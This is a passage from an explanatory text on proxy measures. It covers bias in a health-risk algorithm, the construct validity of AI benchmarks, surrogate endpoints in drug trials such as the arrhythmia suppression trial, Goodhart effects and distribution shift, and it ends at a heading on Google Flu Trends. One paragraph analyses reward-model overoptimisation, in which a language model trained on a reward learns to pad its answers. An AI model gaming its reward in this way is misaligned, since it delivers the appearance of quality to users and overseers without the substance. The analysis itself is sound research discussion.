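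Doctors make the final decisions on enrolment, but they corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and the difference between the two figures could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have given 26.9 per cent.

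Whether cost was the wrong measure still depends on the target. The programme existed partly to save money, and the score accurately forecast next year's spending. But total cost is a doubtful choice even for saving money. These programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home, so avoidable cost fits the aim better.

### How a high correlation hides an error in one group

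A proxy can look good overall and still fail one group almost completely, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 90 per cent of patients belong to a majority and 10 per cent to a minority, and need is normally distributed in both groups with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy equals need plus random noise with a variance of 0.25, so its correlation with need is 0.89. If the proxy reads one point lower for everyone in the minority, the correlation falls only to 0.86, because the minority is small and the proxy still ranks people well within each group. But if a programme admits the top 3 per cent of readings, the minority's share of places falls from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. Very high readings are rare, so losing one point puts nearly all the minority patients who would otherwise have qualified below the cutoff.

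The random noise in this example does not reduce either group's share of the places. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) draws a similar distinction for linear regression. If the proxy's errors are unrelated to the true outcome and to the predictors, a regression trained on the proxy gives, on average, the same coefficients as one trained on the true outcome. If they are related, the predictions can be systematically wrong. When comparing proxies, it therefore helps to check which groups or variables the errors are related to, as well as how large the errors are.

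Giving a model more information can make this kind of error worse. Suppose 30 per cent of people released from prison reoffend in each of two equally large districts, but police arrest two-thirds of the reoffenders in one and one-third in the other. A model trained on arrests, without district as a predictor, predicts 15 per cent for everyone. Adding district changes the predictions to 20 per cent and 10 per cent, which are more accurate for arrest but wrongly imply that the risk of reoffending differs between the districts. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) derives conditions under which leaving out a predictor is guaranteed to improve predictions of the true outcome.

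Another useful check is whether a model predicts something it shouldn't. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) tests whether an algorithm predicts acceptable proxies for the target rather than an unacceptable one, such as race, gender or an unintended outcome. A model can predict an acceptable proxy well and still fail this test.

### What followed the study

The researchers took their results to the software's manufacturer. The company repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then replaced the training label with an index combining health and cost, and kept the rest of the model's training the same. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84 per cent.

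This is strong evidence that changing the label can change the predictions, but the comparison used existing records, so it doesn't show that patients became healthier. The figure may also overstate the improvement, because the new label and the standard used to judge it both relied on measures of health. At the time of publication, the researchers and the manufacturer were still working on a better label for a future version of the software.

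By 2021, the group had worked with dozens of organisations. The *Playbook* reports that they found badly chosen labels far more often than algorithms that had the right target but predicted it poorly for some populations. This finding comes from the group's own projects, so a survey of all algorithms in use might give a different result.

In one of those projects, they examined the Emergency Severity Index, which nearly every US emergency department uses to rank patients. The index depends partly on how many resources staff expect a patient to use, and resource use varies with race and insurance. Emergency doctors and nurses listed the conditions they would least want to miss, and a team of doctors and data scientists translated the list into diagnoses, laboratory tests and outcomes in the hospital's records. The index was much better at catching these conditions in White patients than in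 Black patients. The project was still doing the preparatory work for a replacement.

### Five sources of bias, one of them about the label

Changing the label can't fix every mismatch between a target and the data. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) separates two steps in building a predictive model. In the measurement step, developers choose which recorded outcome will stand for the target. In the prediction step, they train a model to forecast that outcome. They can test the forecasts on data they set aside, but this doesn't test their choice of outcome, because the data don't include the target itself.

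Guerdan and colleagues use "target variable bias" for systematic differences between the outcome people care about and the one in their data, and identify five sources of it. A court that wants to know who would reoffend if released could run into all five:

- Outcome measurement error: the recorded outcome differs systematically from the target. Arrest records miss some offences, and may miss more of them in some places than in others.
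- Intervention effects: earlier decisions changed the outcome. Supervision may have kept some people out of trouble, who then look safe to release without it.
- Selective labels: the outcome is visible only after certain decisions. The court can observe new offences only among the people it released.
- Selection bias: earlier decisions depended on people's characteristics. If judges released few people from one group, the data say little about that group.
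- Confounding: something missing from the records influenced both the decision and the outcome. A judge may have noticed signs of distress in the courtroom that also made reoffending more likely.

Of the five, only outcome measurement error is directly about the choice of label. It is also the only one that can arise when decisions don't affect outcomes, as when people rate comments for toxicity. The other four arise because earlier decisions changed the outcomes or determined which outcomes anyone could see, so a court would still face them even if it recorded every offence accurately.

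*Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) makes the same point about medicine. A model trained on how ill patients actually were can still be wrong about how ill they would have been in other circumstances, and better labels cannot completely solve that problem. But choosing the label carefully can help. Chouldechova and colleagues chose placement in care as their label partly because hotline staff don't make placement decisions, so staff who trust the tool can't directly make its predictions come true.

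Researchers often don't check whether a proxy measures its target. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on people making decisions with the help of predictive models, and 66 of them treated the proxy and the target as equivalent. Such an experiment can show that a tool helps people predict the recorded outcome, but not that it improves their decisions about the outcome they care about.

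### Whether AI benchmarks measure what they claim

A benchmark for language models is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, but its creators often present the score as a measure of something much broader, such as reasoning or safety. The benchmark therefore needs construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews how benchmark papers deal with this. It started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model screened out all but 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445. The reviewers recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks and scoring it used, and how its creators supported their claims.

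Of the 445 papers, 78.2 per cent defined what they were measuring, but 47.8 per cent of the definitions were contested. Only 53.4 per cent offered evidence for the benchmark's construct validity. All the questions came from readily accessible data in 12.3 per cent of cases, and some did in another 27.0 per cent. Fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks. Just 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

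A benchmark built from convenient questions may not measure the intended skill. The AIME, a mathematics competition for school pupils, doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's score on these questions won't predict how it handles larger numbers. Demands unrelated to the skill can also distort scores. About a fifth of the benchmarks they reviewed required answers in a structured format, and a model that can solve the problem may still lose marks for formatting.

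The review describes what papers reported, and a benchmark can be valid even if its creators never argued that it was. The review also didn't test whether better measures were available, so it can't show how many of the benchmarks were poorly chosen. The reviewers' judgements were uncertain too. When a second reviewer coded 46 of the papers, agreement averaged 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The papers date from 2018 to 2024, and the review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

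Correlations between benchmarks give more direct evidence. If several mathematics benchmarks measure mathematical ability, models that do well on one should do well on the others, which psychologists call convergent validity. Their scores should also correlate more strongly with one another than with scores on, say, history trivia, which is called discriminant validity. If all the benchmarks correlate equally, there is little reason to believe that the mathematics ones measure anything specifically mathematical.

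In the master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) applied this reasoning to the scores of 4,395 models on 19 kinds of task, from following logical arguments to detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. Kearns then used factor analysis, a statistical method for identifying a few hidden abilities that could explain the pattern of scores. In a standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variation the tasks shared, and larger models tended to score higher on it. Tasks with quite different names may therefore have measured something closely tied to a model's size.

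Kearns proposed a model in which size influences abilities, and abilities influence scores along an S-shaped curve. This model replaced the dominant factor with three that accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variation. Kearns attributes the improvement partly to treating size separately. But a version with the curve and without size gave almost the same split (41, 37 and 14 per cent), so the curve seems to have caused most of the change. All three factors still correlated with size.

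A further test used the estimated abilities to predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. The new model had an average squared error of 1.156, against 1.473 for an existing method, and did better on 12 of the 19 tasks. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.637), and a single task accounts for about 70 per cent of it. Methods like this can show that benchmarks overlap, but they can't yet show that a benchmark measures the ability in its name, let alone that a high score will mean good performance with real users.

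### Replacing the measure or narrowing the claim

Sometimes the easiest remedy is to narrow the claim. GSM8K is a widely used benchmark of grade-school word problems, and its creators describe it as useful for probing reasoning. Bean and colleagues consider it generally valid for grade-school mathematics but find it unclear whether that validity extends to logical reasoning. Someone who only needs to measure grade-school mathematics can keep the benchmark and drop the claim about reasoning.

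If the decision depends on the broader target, the measure has to change. Obermeyer and colleagues write that developing new labels requires a deep understanding of the field, the ability to find and extract the relevant data, and room to experiment. The new measure may also be worse for other purposes. In their experiment, the model trained on chronic conditions captured 12.1 per cent of total costs, against 16.5 per cent for the model trained on cost, so it would be less useful to a health system that also wanted to control spending. In benchmarks, written answers are more realistic than multiple-choice ones but cost more to grade. Results on a new benchmark are also hard to compare with older scores unless somebody runs the same models on both.

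Replacing a measure fails when the new one has the same fault. A chronic condition appears in the records only if the patient sees a doctor who diagnoses it. If barriers to care keep more Black patients from being diagnosed, the 26.3 per cent difference is an underestimate, and a model trained on diagnoses will still be biased. The *Playbook* acknowledges this and recommends comparing several measures of health. The comparison helps only if the measures don't all share the same error. Blood pressure readings depend less on a doctor's judgement than diagnoses do, but they too exist only for patients who attend appointments.

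Replacing the measure also fails when people disagree about the target. Two groups with different ideas of "harmlessness" could each have good reason to reject the other's benchmark, and more data from either benchmark wouldn't settle which to use. They would have to agree on a definition or report separate scores.

Lowering the cut-off doesn't make up for a poor measure. In the health study, correcting the bias would have raised the Black share of selected patients at every cut-off above the median, so a larger programme using the same scores would still have passed over sicker Black patients in favour of healthier White ones. If an organisation can't find a better label in its existing data, the *Playbook* recommends that it consider collecting new data, and suspend the algorithm if it still can't fix the problem.

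## Checking whether the proxy predicts the effects of acting

Suppose the school adopts the ten-minute quiz, which identifies eight of the ten pupils who know least. It then gives some pupils revision cards and finds that they score higher on the quiz than the others. The quiz is still good at picking out pupils who need help, but the higher scores don't show that the cards improved anyone's arithmetic. The cards may give pupils practice at the kind of question the quiz uses, or take up time they would have spent on topics the quiz leaves out. The school's earlier comparison of quiz scores with knowledge can't rule this out, because none of the pupils had used the cards then.

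A proxy that predicts the target among people who receive no intervention therefore needs a separate check before anyone uses it to judge one. Medicine has the most developed theory of this problem because drug trials rely heavily on surrogate endpoints, which make trials shorter and smaller. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) reports that between 17 and 78 per cent of trials use a surrogate as a primary outcome, depending on the disease and the definition.

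### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, some people have a form of arrhythmia in which extra heartbeats start in the lower chambers of the heart. These people are more likely to die suddenly. Kallus and Mao (2020), in *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects*, recount that US regulators approved drugs for these patients because the drugs suppressed the extra beats.

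The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing the extra beats would save lives. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), investigators first used a portable heart monitor to find a drug (encainide, flecainide or moricizine) that suppressed each patient's extra beats. By the end of March 1989, they had recruited 2,309 patients and suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. They then randomly assigned those 1,727 to an active drug or a placebo.

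Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died (7.7 per cent), compared with 22 of the 725 taking the matching placebos (3.0 per cent). The relative risk was 2.5, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5. The drugs even increased the events doctors had hoped to prevent, with 4.5 per cent of patients on the drugs dying of arrhythmia or having a cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2 per cent on placebo.

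Everyone in this comparison had already responded to a drug, so measuring the extra beats more carefully would have given no warning. The selection of responders also cannot explain the difference in deaths, because both groups consisted of responders.

The investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the final count was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how the trial continued with moricizine, under new entry rules meant to enrol patients at greater risk of serious arrhythmia.

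Kallus and Mao repeat an uncertain estimate that these drugs caused 50,000 excess deaths in the United States. At the trial's rate of about 4.6 excess deaths per hundred patients, reaching that total would require treating more than a million similar patients for ten months each. The *Preliminary report* also left open whether the results applied to other kinds of patients, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have since applied them too broadly.

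### The surrogate paradox

*Criteria for surrogate end points* introduced the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment improves the surrogate and improving the surrogate improves the outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 40 per cent of untreated patients have an arrhythmia. Of these, 10 per cent die within a year, compared with 4 per cent of patients without one, and the arrhythmia causes the difference. A drug cuts the share with an arrhythmia to 10 per cent, but it also damages the heart in another way, which adds 5 percentage points to each treated patient's risk of dying within a year.

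| | Deaths among patients with arrhythmia | Deaths among patients without arrhythmia | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 10% (of 40% of patients) | 4% (of 60%) | 6.4% |
| Drug, if it only suppressed arrhythmia | 10% (of 10%) | 4% (of 90%) | 4.6% |
| Drug, with its other effect | 15% (of 10%) | 9% (of 90%) | 9.6% |

Suppressing arrhythmia saves 1.8 lives per hundred patients, but the drug's other effect causes 5 deaths, so deaths rise by 3.2. Within each group, patients with an arrhythmia are still 6 points more likely to die than patients without one. A doctor who followed only patients on the drug would find that arrhythmia predicted death just as it had before.

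Recalibration on untreated patients doesn't help here. It would assign a 10 per cent risk of death to patients with an arrhythmia and a 4 per cent risk to those without one. These risks are correct for patients not taking the drug, but applying them to treated patients predicts that deaths will fall to 4.6 per cent, when deaths actually rise.

### Three routes to the paradox

*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes three situations in which the paradox may arise. In one, the treatment directly affects the outcome in a way that works against its effect through the surrogate, as in the invented example.

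The surrogate and the outcome may also share a common cause. Suppose scarring of the heart causes both the arrhythmia and the extra deaths, and the arrhythmia itself is harmless. A drug that suppresses the arrhythmia without affecting the scars will save nobody, so deaths will stay at 6.4 per cent, or rise if the drug has fatal side effects. Ayupova, Solovyeva and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases*, describe a real case in which a surrogate improved without the expected benefit. People with more HDL, the "good" cholesterol, tend to have less heart disease, but drugs that raised HDL did not consistently reduce heart attacks and similar events.

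The paradox can also arise when the people whose surrogate the treatment changes are not the people who would benefit from that change. Suppose suppressing arrhythmia would lower the risk of death by 10 points in half of patients and raise it by 4 points in the other half. Suppressing it in everyone would lower the average risk by 3 points. But a drug that suppresses arrhythmia only in the patients whom suppression harms raises the overall risk of death by 2 points, even if it has no side effects.

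*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* follows the statistician Tyler VanderWeele in turning these routes into questions about a surrogate. Might the treatment harm patients directly? Might a common cause explain the correlation? Might the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those whose outcomes depend on it? If the answer to each is "probably not", the surrogate deserves more confidence, but answering them takes judgement. In the arrhythmia case, doctors who didn't know the drugs were harmful could have wrongly answered "probably not" to the first question.

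### Conditions that exclude it

Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017), in *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*, set out a criterion from Wu and colleagues that relies on measured averages instead. Score both the surrogate and the outcome so that higher is better. Let f(s, t) be the average outcome among patients with surrogate reading s, where t is 1 for the drug and 0 for placebo. The criterion has two conditions:

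- In at least one of the two groups, f never falls as s rises.
- At every reading, patients on the drug do at least as well as patients on placebo, so f(s, 1) ≥ f(s, 0).

Suppose also that the drug improves the surrogate, in the sense that patients on it are at least as likely as patients on placebo to exceed any given reading. Then in a randomised trial the drug can't make the average outcome worse. To see why, take the case where better readings go with better outcomes on placebo, and write P(s | t) for the share of each group with reading s:

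Σ f(s, 0) P(s | 0) ≤ Σ f(s, 0) P(s | 1) ≤ Σ f(s, 1) P(s | 1)

The left side is the average outcome on placebo. Shifting patients to the better readings seen on the drug can't lower that average, because better readings go with better outcomes. Replacing placebo outcomes with drug outcomes at each reading can't lower it either, by the second condition. The result is the average outcome on the drug.

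Among patients without an arrhythmia in the invented example, 96 per cent of the untreated patients survive but only 91 per cent of those on the drug do, so the second condition fails. But checking that condition requires measuring how many patients die on the drug, and the surrogate was meant to make that measurement unnecessary. The criterion can help researchers decide whether to trust a surrogate in later trials of similar drugs, but it can't replace the first trial.

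Ruling out the paradox on average doesn't rule out harm to individual patients. Ma and colleagues cite warfarin, which prevents strokes but can cause fatal bleeding. They also give a numerical example in which the treatment never worsens anyone's surrogate and a better surrogate never worsens anyone's outcome. The treatment improves the average outcome by 3 points, but it harms 23.5 per cent of patients and helps 26.5 per cent.

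### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal test of a surrogate. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain the idea: a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. The central requirement is that once researchers know a patient's surrogate reading, knowing which treatment the patient received gives them no further information about the patient's risk. If λ is the death rate at a given time, S the surrogate and Z the treatment, then:

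λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S)

The surrogate must also predict the outcome, and any effect of the treatment on the surrogate must change the average risk.

The invented drug rightly fails the central requirement, because patients without an arrhythmia die at 4 per cent untreated and 9 per cent on the drug. But the requirement also rejects surrogates that could be useful. Suppose the arrhythmia causes 3 of the 6 points of extra risk and scarring causes the other 3, and a drug with no side effects suppresses the arrhythmia in three-quarters of the patients who have it. Deaths fall from 6.4 to 5.5 per cent. The treated patients without an arrhythmia now include many with scarred hearts, so 5 per cent of them die, compared with 4 per cent of untreated patients without an arrhythmia. The surrogate therefore fails the requirement, even though the drug's whole benefit comes from suppressing the arrhythmia.

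Common causes like the scarring are hard to rule out, and randomisation doesn't remove them, because it makes the treated and untreated groups alike at the start but doesn't randomly assign the arrhythmia. Kallus and Mao conclude that Prentice's central requirement is very unlikely to hold in practice. Meeting the requirement isn't conclusive either. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that comparing patients with the same reading is different from experimentally holding the reading fixed. The case constructed by Ma and colleagues meets the requirement exactly, even though the treatment harms 23.5 per cent of patients.

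Later researchers tried to estimate what proportion of a treatment's effect passes through the surrogate. In the invented example, suppression changes deaths by −1.8 points and the total change is +3.2, which gives a proportion of −56 per cent. This can't sensibly be read as a share, because the two changes have opposite signs. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) adds that causal methods for estimating the proportion depend on untestable assumptions.

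### Associations among patients and among trials

Another approach is to look at the results of earlier trials. Buyse and colleagues distinguish a patient-level association, where people with better surrogate readings have better outcomes, from a trial-level association, where treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. A patient-level association helps a doctor judge how a patient is likely to do, but someone choosing between treatments needs a trial-level one.

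To measure the trial-level association, researchers plot the treatment's effect on the outcome against its effect on the surrogate, with one point for each randomised trial (or each comparison within a trial). They then fit a line and report R², the share of the variation in effects on the outcome that the line accounts for.

One surrogate used in breast cancer trials is pathological complete response, which means that pathologists find no remaining invasive cancer after drug treatment and surgery. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with a complete response had recurrences and other such events at 0.44 times the rate of the rest. Yet the amount by which a treatment raised the response rate was almost no help in predicting how much it would delay recurrence or death (trial-level R² 0.03, confidence interval 0 to 0.25).

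The other surrogate is disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. Buyse and colleagues describe 8 trials, with 21,480 patients, of drugs given after surgery for early cancers with high levels of the protein HER2. The patient-level correlation with overall survival was 0.90, and the trial-level R² was 0.85 (interval 0.67 to 1.00). It took about 6 years for a fifth of patients to relapse or die and about 13 years for a fifth to die, so using the surrogate could halve the length of a trial.

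However, part of the association is built in, because every death counts as an event in both measures. The analysis also left out one outlying trial. Kemp and Prasad (2017), in *Surrogate endpoints in oncology*, describe a German health agency's rule that a surrogate is proven only if the lower limit for the correlation R is at least 0.85. Disease-free survival narrowly misses this threshold, with a lower limit of 0.82 (the square root of 0.67). Complete response clearly fails, because its upper limit is 0.5 and the agency counts an upper limit of 0.7 or less as proof that a surrogate is invalid. Kemp and Prasad call these cut-offs arbitrary but useful.

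A high R² also doesn't show that a drug does more good than harm. Imagine a family of drugs like the invented one, which suppress arrhythmia by different amounts but all add 5 percentage points to the risk of death. A drug that lowers the share of patients with an arrhythmia by r points changes deaths by 5 − 0.06r points. Every trial falls exactly on this line, so R² is 1, but every drug in the family kills more patients than it saves. To break even, a drug would have to lower the share by 83 points, and only 40 per cent of patients have an arrhythmia. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the surrogate that would reliably indicate a benefit. Kemp and Prasad warn that researchers may try many thresholds until one works by chance.

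Shafie Khorassani and colleagues instead estimate the probability that a new trial will find a benefit on the surrogate and harm on the outcome. They show that when the treatment's effects are small, this risk can remain even if the trial-level correlation is strong. They also calculate the risk separately for different groups of patients, since a drug may be riskier for some than for others.

A trial-level association can disappear even if the surrogate lies on the only path from treatment to survival. Buyse and colleagues point out that doctors often change a patient's treatment after seeing the surrogate. If patients without a complete response then receive stronger drugs that prolong their lives, the group with fewer complete responses may survive just as long as the other group.

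Many decisions rest on surrogates that nobody has checked this way. Kemp and Prasad report that US regulators approved cancer drugs for 55 uses based on surrogates between 2009 and 2014, and that for 36 of these approvals there was no trial-level study of the surrogate. Where studies exist, they often miss much of the evidence. Five reviews that searched exhaustively could obtain data from only 352 of the 684 relevant trials.

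### Principal stratification

Principal stratification, which Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin introduced in 2002, sorts patients by the value their surrogate would take under each treatment. If the invented drug never causes an arrhythmia, there are three groups. Sixty per cent of patients wouldn't have an arrhythmia with or without the drug, 10 per cent would have one either way, and 30 per cent would have one only without the drug.

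Weir and Taylor explain that a principal surrogate must satisfy causal necessity, which means that a treatment can affect the outcome only if it affects the surrogate. A surrogate fails this condition if the treatment changes the outcome for patients whose surrogate it leaves unchanged. The invented drug leaves arrhythmia unchanged in 70 per cent of patients but adds 5 points to their risk, so arrhythmia does not satisfy causal necessity.

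In the version where scarring causes all the extra deaths and the drug has no side effects, arrhythmia satisfies causal necessity because the drug doesn't change anyone's risk of dying. But someone who saw arrhythmia fall from 40 to 10 per cent would wrongly expect a benefit. Causal necessity guarantees that a drug has no effect on the outcome if it has no effect on the surrogate, but a drug can still improve the surrogate without improving the outcome. Frangakis and Rubin therefore also required the surrogate to predict outcomes well in future studies.

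Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug over the same period. An untreated patient with an arrhythmia might belong to the group the drug would help or to the group it wouldn't, so researchers need further assumptions to estimate the results for each group.

### Recent methods

Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues (2026) extend these methods in *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* to screen thousands of genes as possible surrogates across several trials. For each trial, they calculate the chance that a randomly chosen treated person does better than a randomly chosen untreated one, counting ties as half, first on the outcome and then on the surrogate. They average the difference between these two chances across trials and accept a surrogate only if the data show that the average is close to zero. They also recommend estimating the range of differences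 to expect in a new trial, because an average near zero can hide large differences in individual trials.

The method was applied to gene activity as a surrogate for the antibody response to flu vaccines. In a separate test on simpler data, its results agreed closely with those of an established trial-level method. But antibody levels are often themselves surrogates for protection against illness, so a gene that predicts them may be linked to protection only indirectly.

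The measure also works better for some outcomes than others. For the invented drug, the chance is 0.65 for arrhythmia and 0.484 for survival, a difference of −0.166. Without the harmful side effect, the difference would still be −0.141, because few patients die and so the drug can have only a small effect on deaths. A bound of 0.1, which Hughes and colleagues use in their simulations, would reject arrhythmia as a proxy in both cases, although the drug is dangerous only in the first.

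*Assessing surrogate heterogeneity in real world data using meta-learners* looks for the kinds of patients in whom a surrogate is strong enough to use. It does this for two measures of blood sugar, using records of patients who were not randomly assigned to treatments. Using such records makes far more data available, but the results depend on the records including everything that influenced both the treatment and the patients' health.

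### Randomised evidence on both measures

The remedy is to randomly assign the intervention and measure both the proxy and the target. To justify relying on the proxy later, researchers need several such trials of the same class of intervention. Kemp and Prasad stress that an oncology surrogate is validated only for a particular tumour, stage of treatment and type of drug. Even then, the surrogate may fail to predict the target if a new drug works differently or conditions change.

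Choosing a surrogate that correlates better with individual patients' outcomes is the wrong remedy, because complete response in breast cancer was already strongly associated with them.

If waiting for every outcome is impractical, researchers can still collect some. Kallus and Mao use surrogates to supplement outcome data, measuring the surrogate in every patient and the outcome in a subset, then combining the two to estimate the treatment's effect. Their method doesn't need Prentice's requirement, but whether a patient's outcome is observed must depend only on recorded information. The surrogate adds most when many outcomes are missing and when it predicts differences in outcomes that patients' characteristics before treatment don't explain. Manyara and colleagues advise trial teams to consider recording the target outcome even if the trial is too small to detect an effect on it, because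 the data can reveal harms and help validate the surrogate.

Regulators sometimes have to act before these data exist. *Utilizing surrogate endpoints in clinical research* (Esteban, Patino and Ferreira, 2026) describes vaccines against group B streptococcus, a bacterium that kills newborn babies. Because the disease is uncommon, a trial counting cases would have to be very large, so a new trial is examining immune responses instead. Esteban and colleagues expect studies after approval to confirm the benefit.

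A promise to run follow-up trials may not be enough on its own. Kemp and Prasad report that of 36 cancer drugs US regulators approved on surrogates between 2004 and 2008, 18 failed to improve survival in later trials, 5 improved it, and 13 still had unknown effects after a median of 4.4 years. They recommend relying on a surrogate only once a trial measuring survival or quality of life has finished recruiting.

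### Whether this is a Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant would class the arrhythmia case as the causal variant of Goodhart's law, in which someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't raise the target. The drugs fit that description, but a single intervention is enough to cause the failure, even if nobody is searching for high scores.

In the invented example, the proxy works for selecting patients but not for intervening. Among untreated patients, 4 per cent of those without an arrhythmia die, compared with 6.4 per cent overall. If a doctor gives everyone the drug, 90 per cent are free of arrhythmia, but 9.6 per cent die.

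*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) blurs this difference by treating the causal variant as a generalisation of the regressional one. In its example, longer answers from a language model tend to be better because informative answers are longer, but selecting for length produces longer answers of no higher quality. If longer answers are more informative on average, though, picking the longest from an unchanged pool should also pick more informative ones. The example works if the reward model already rewards informativeness, so that any extra length is noise, or if training leads the model to pad its answers, which is an intervention on length rather than a selection from a fixed pool.

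Optimisation can explain why so many people took the drugs tested in the arrhythmia trial, but not why the drugs killed patients. Doctors chose each patient's drug because it suppressed extra beats, and companies had sold the drugs for that purpose. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* presents the philosopher Bennett Holman's argument that the episode was an instance of massive bias from industry sponsorship. But a patient who received the same drug by mistake would have faced the same danger. Looking for strong suppressors may have led companies towards more dangerous drugs, but a trial that compares these drugs with placebo can't test that.

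*Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* draws a more useful distinction, between causal beliefs that were wrong from the start and those that were right at first but became outdated, either because conditions changed or because others optimised against them. The belief that suppressing extra beats would save these patients seems to have been wrong from the start.

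Comparing treated with untreated patients would count the drug's whole effect as part of G₂ − G₁, the part of the gap due to optimisation. To separate the drug's effect from that of optimisation, researchers need a group in which nobody chose the drug or the patients for the drug's effect on the surrogate. If the gap is just as large in that group, optimising the surrogate less strongly won't close it and could even do harm. For example, if doctors switched to a milder version of the invented drug that cut arrhythmia by 15 points instead of 30 but still added 5 points of risk, deaths would rise by 4.1 points instead of 3.2.

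## Checking whether conditions have changed

When the school's intake changed, its forty-question arithmetic test went from overstating pupils' knowledge by 5 points on average to understating it by 1. That 6-point fall is the G₁ − G₀ term in the three-term split of the gap. It shows that conditions changed, but not how. The remedy depends on the kind of change, because last year's records are enough to correct for some kinds but don't help with others.

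### Three kinds of change

A distribution shift is a difference between the population the data came from and the population to which people apply the results. Zhao's monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), classifies shifts by what stays the same. Three of the classes matter most for a proxy.

| What changes | Usual name | What stays the same | What a correction requires |
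|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of cases | Covariate shift | The average target among cases with the same recorded features, including the proxy reading | Old data, reweighted to match the new mix |
| How common the target is | Label shift | How often each target value produces each proxy reading | Old error rates and the new frequency |
| The link between target and proxy | Concept shift | Nothing that old data can establish | Fresh observations of the target |

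Suppose ten of last year's 200 pupils had learned arithmetic in another language. The test understated what those ten knew by 15 points and overstated what the other 190 knew by 5, so on average it overstated pupils' knowledge by 4 points. This year, 30 per cent of the intake learned arithmetic in another language. If the test's error for each group hasn't changed, the school can predict the new average error without examining anyone. It counts each of last year's ten pupils six times (30 per cent divided by 5 per cent) and each of the others 0.74 times (70 divided by 95), and predicts that the test will understate pupils' knowledge by 1 point on average. This method, called importance weighting, weights each old case by its group's new share divided by its old share.

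The prediction now depends heavily on ten children. If the gaps within that group have a standard deviation of 10 points, their average is uncertain by about 3 points and the prediction for the whole intake by about 1 point.

If last year's pupils had included no such children, there would be no records of them to reweight. Zhao proves that no method can overcome this. Two schools could have identical records from last year, even though the new kind of pupil knows more than the test suggests in one school and less in the other. Anyone working only from those records would have to make the same prediction for both schools, and would be wrong about at least one.

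Whether the school can tell what changed also depends on what it recorded. If it never recorded which language pupils learned arithmetic in, it will see only that a score of 55 now goes with more knowledge than it used to, which looks like a change in the link between score and knowledge. Zhao warns that naming a shift doesn't guarantee that its assumptions hold. Calling something a covariate shift helps only if there is reason to believe that the part assumed to be stable is stable.

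### A test that is right 90 per cent of the time

Changes in how common the target is can have a surprisingly large effect. Suppose a medical test gives the right result for 90 per cent of sick people and 90 per cent of healthy people. A specialist clinic first uses it on patients, half of whom are sick. A health service then uses it to screen a population in which 5 per cent are sick.

| Among 1,000 people | Half are sick | 5 per cent are sick |
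|---|---|---|
| Sick people who test positive | 450 | 45 |
| Healthy people who test positive | 50 | 95 |
| Positive results that are correct | 90% | 32% |
| Negative results that are correct | 90% | 99.4% |

The test treats each person exactly as before. Positive results are less reliable only because there are now so many healthy people for it to be wrong about. If p is the share of people who are sick, the share of positive results that are correct is:

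0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p))

The health service can correct for this without diagnosing anyone. The share of people who test positive is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.8p. If 14 per cent test positive, p must be 5 per cent, and a positive result means a 32 per cent chance of illness.

That calculation assumes the test still works as it did in the clinic. Suppose instead that half the population is sick with a new strain, and the test detects only 18 per cent of those infected. Positive results again make up 14 per cent of the total (9 per cent from sick people and 5 per cent from healthy ones), but now 64 per cent of them are correct. The health service can't tell the two situations apart by counting positive results. It has to take some of the people tested and find out which of them are sick.

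Both kinds of change can happen together. Screening may reach people at an earlier stage of illness, when the test is more likely to miss it, so moving from clinic to population could lower the 90 per cent detection rate as well as the frequency of illness among those tested.

### Google Flu Trends

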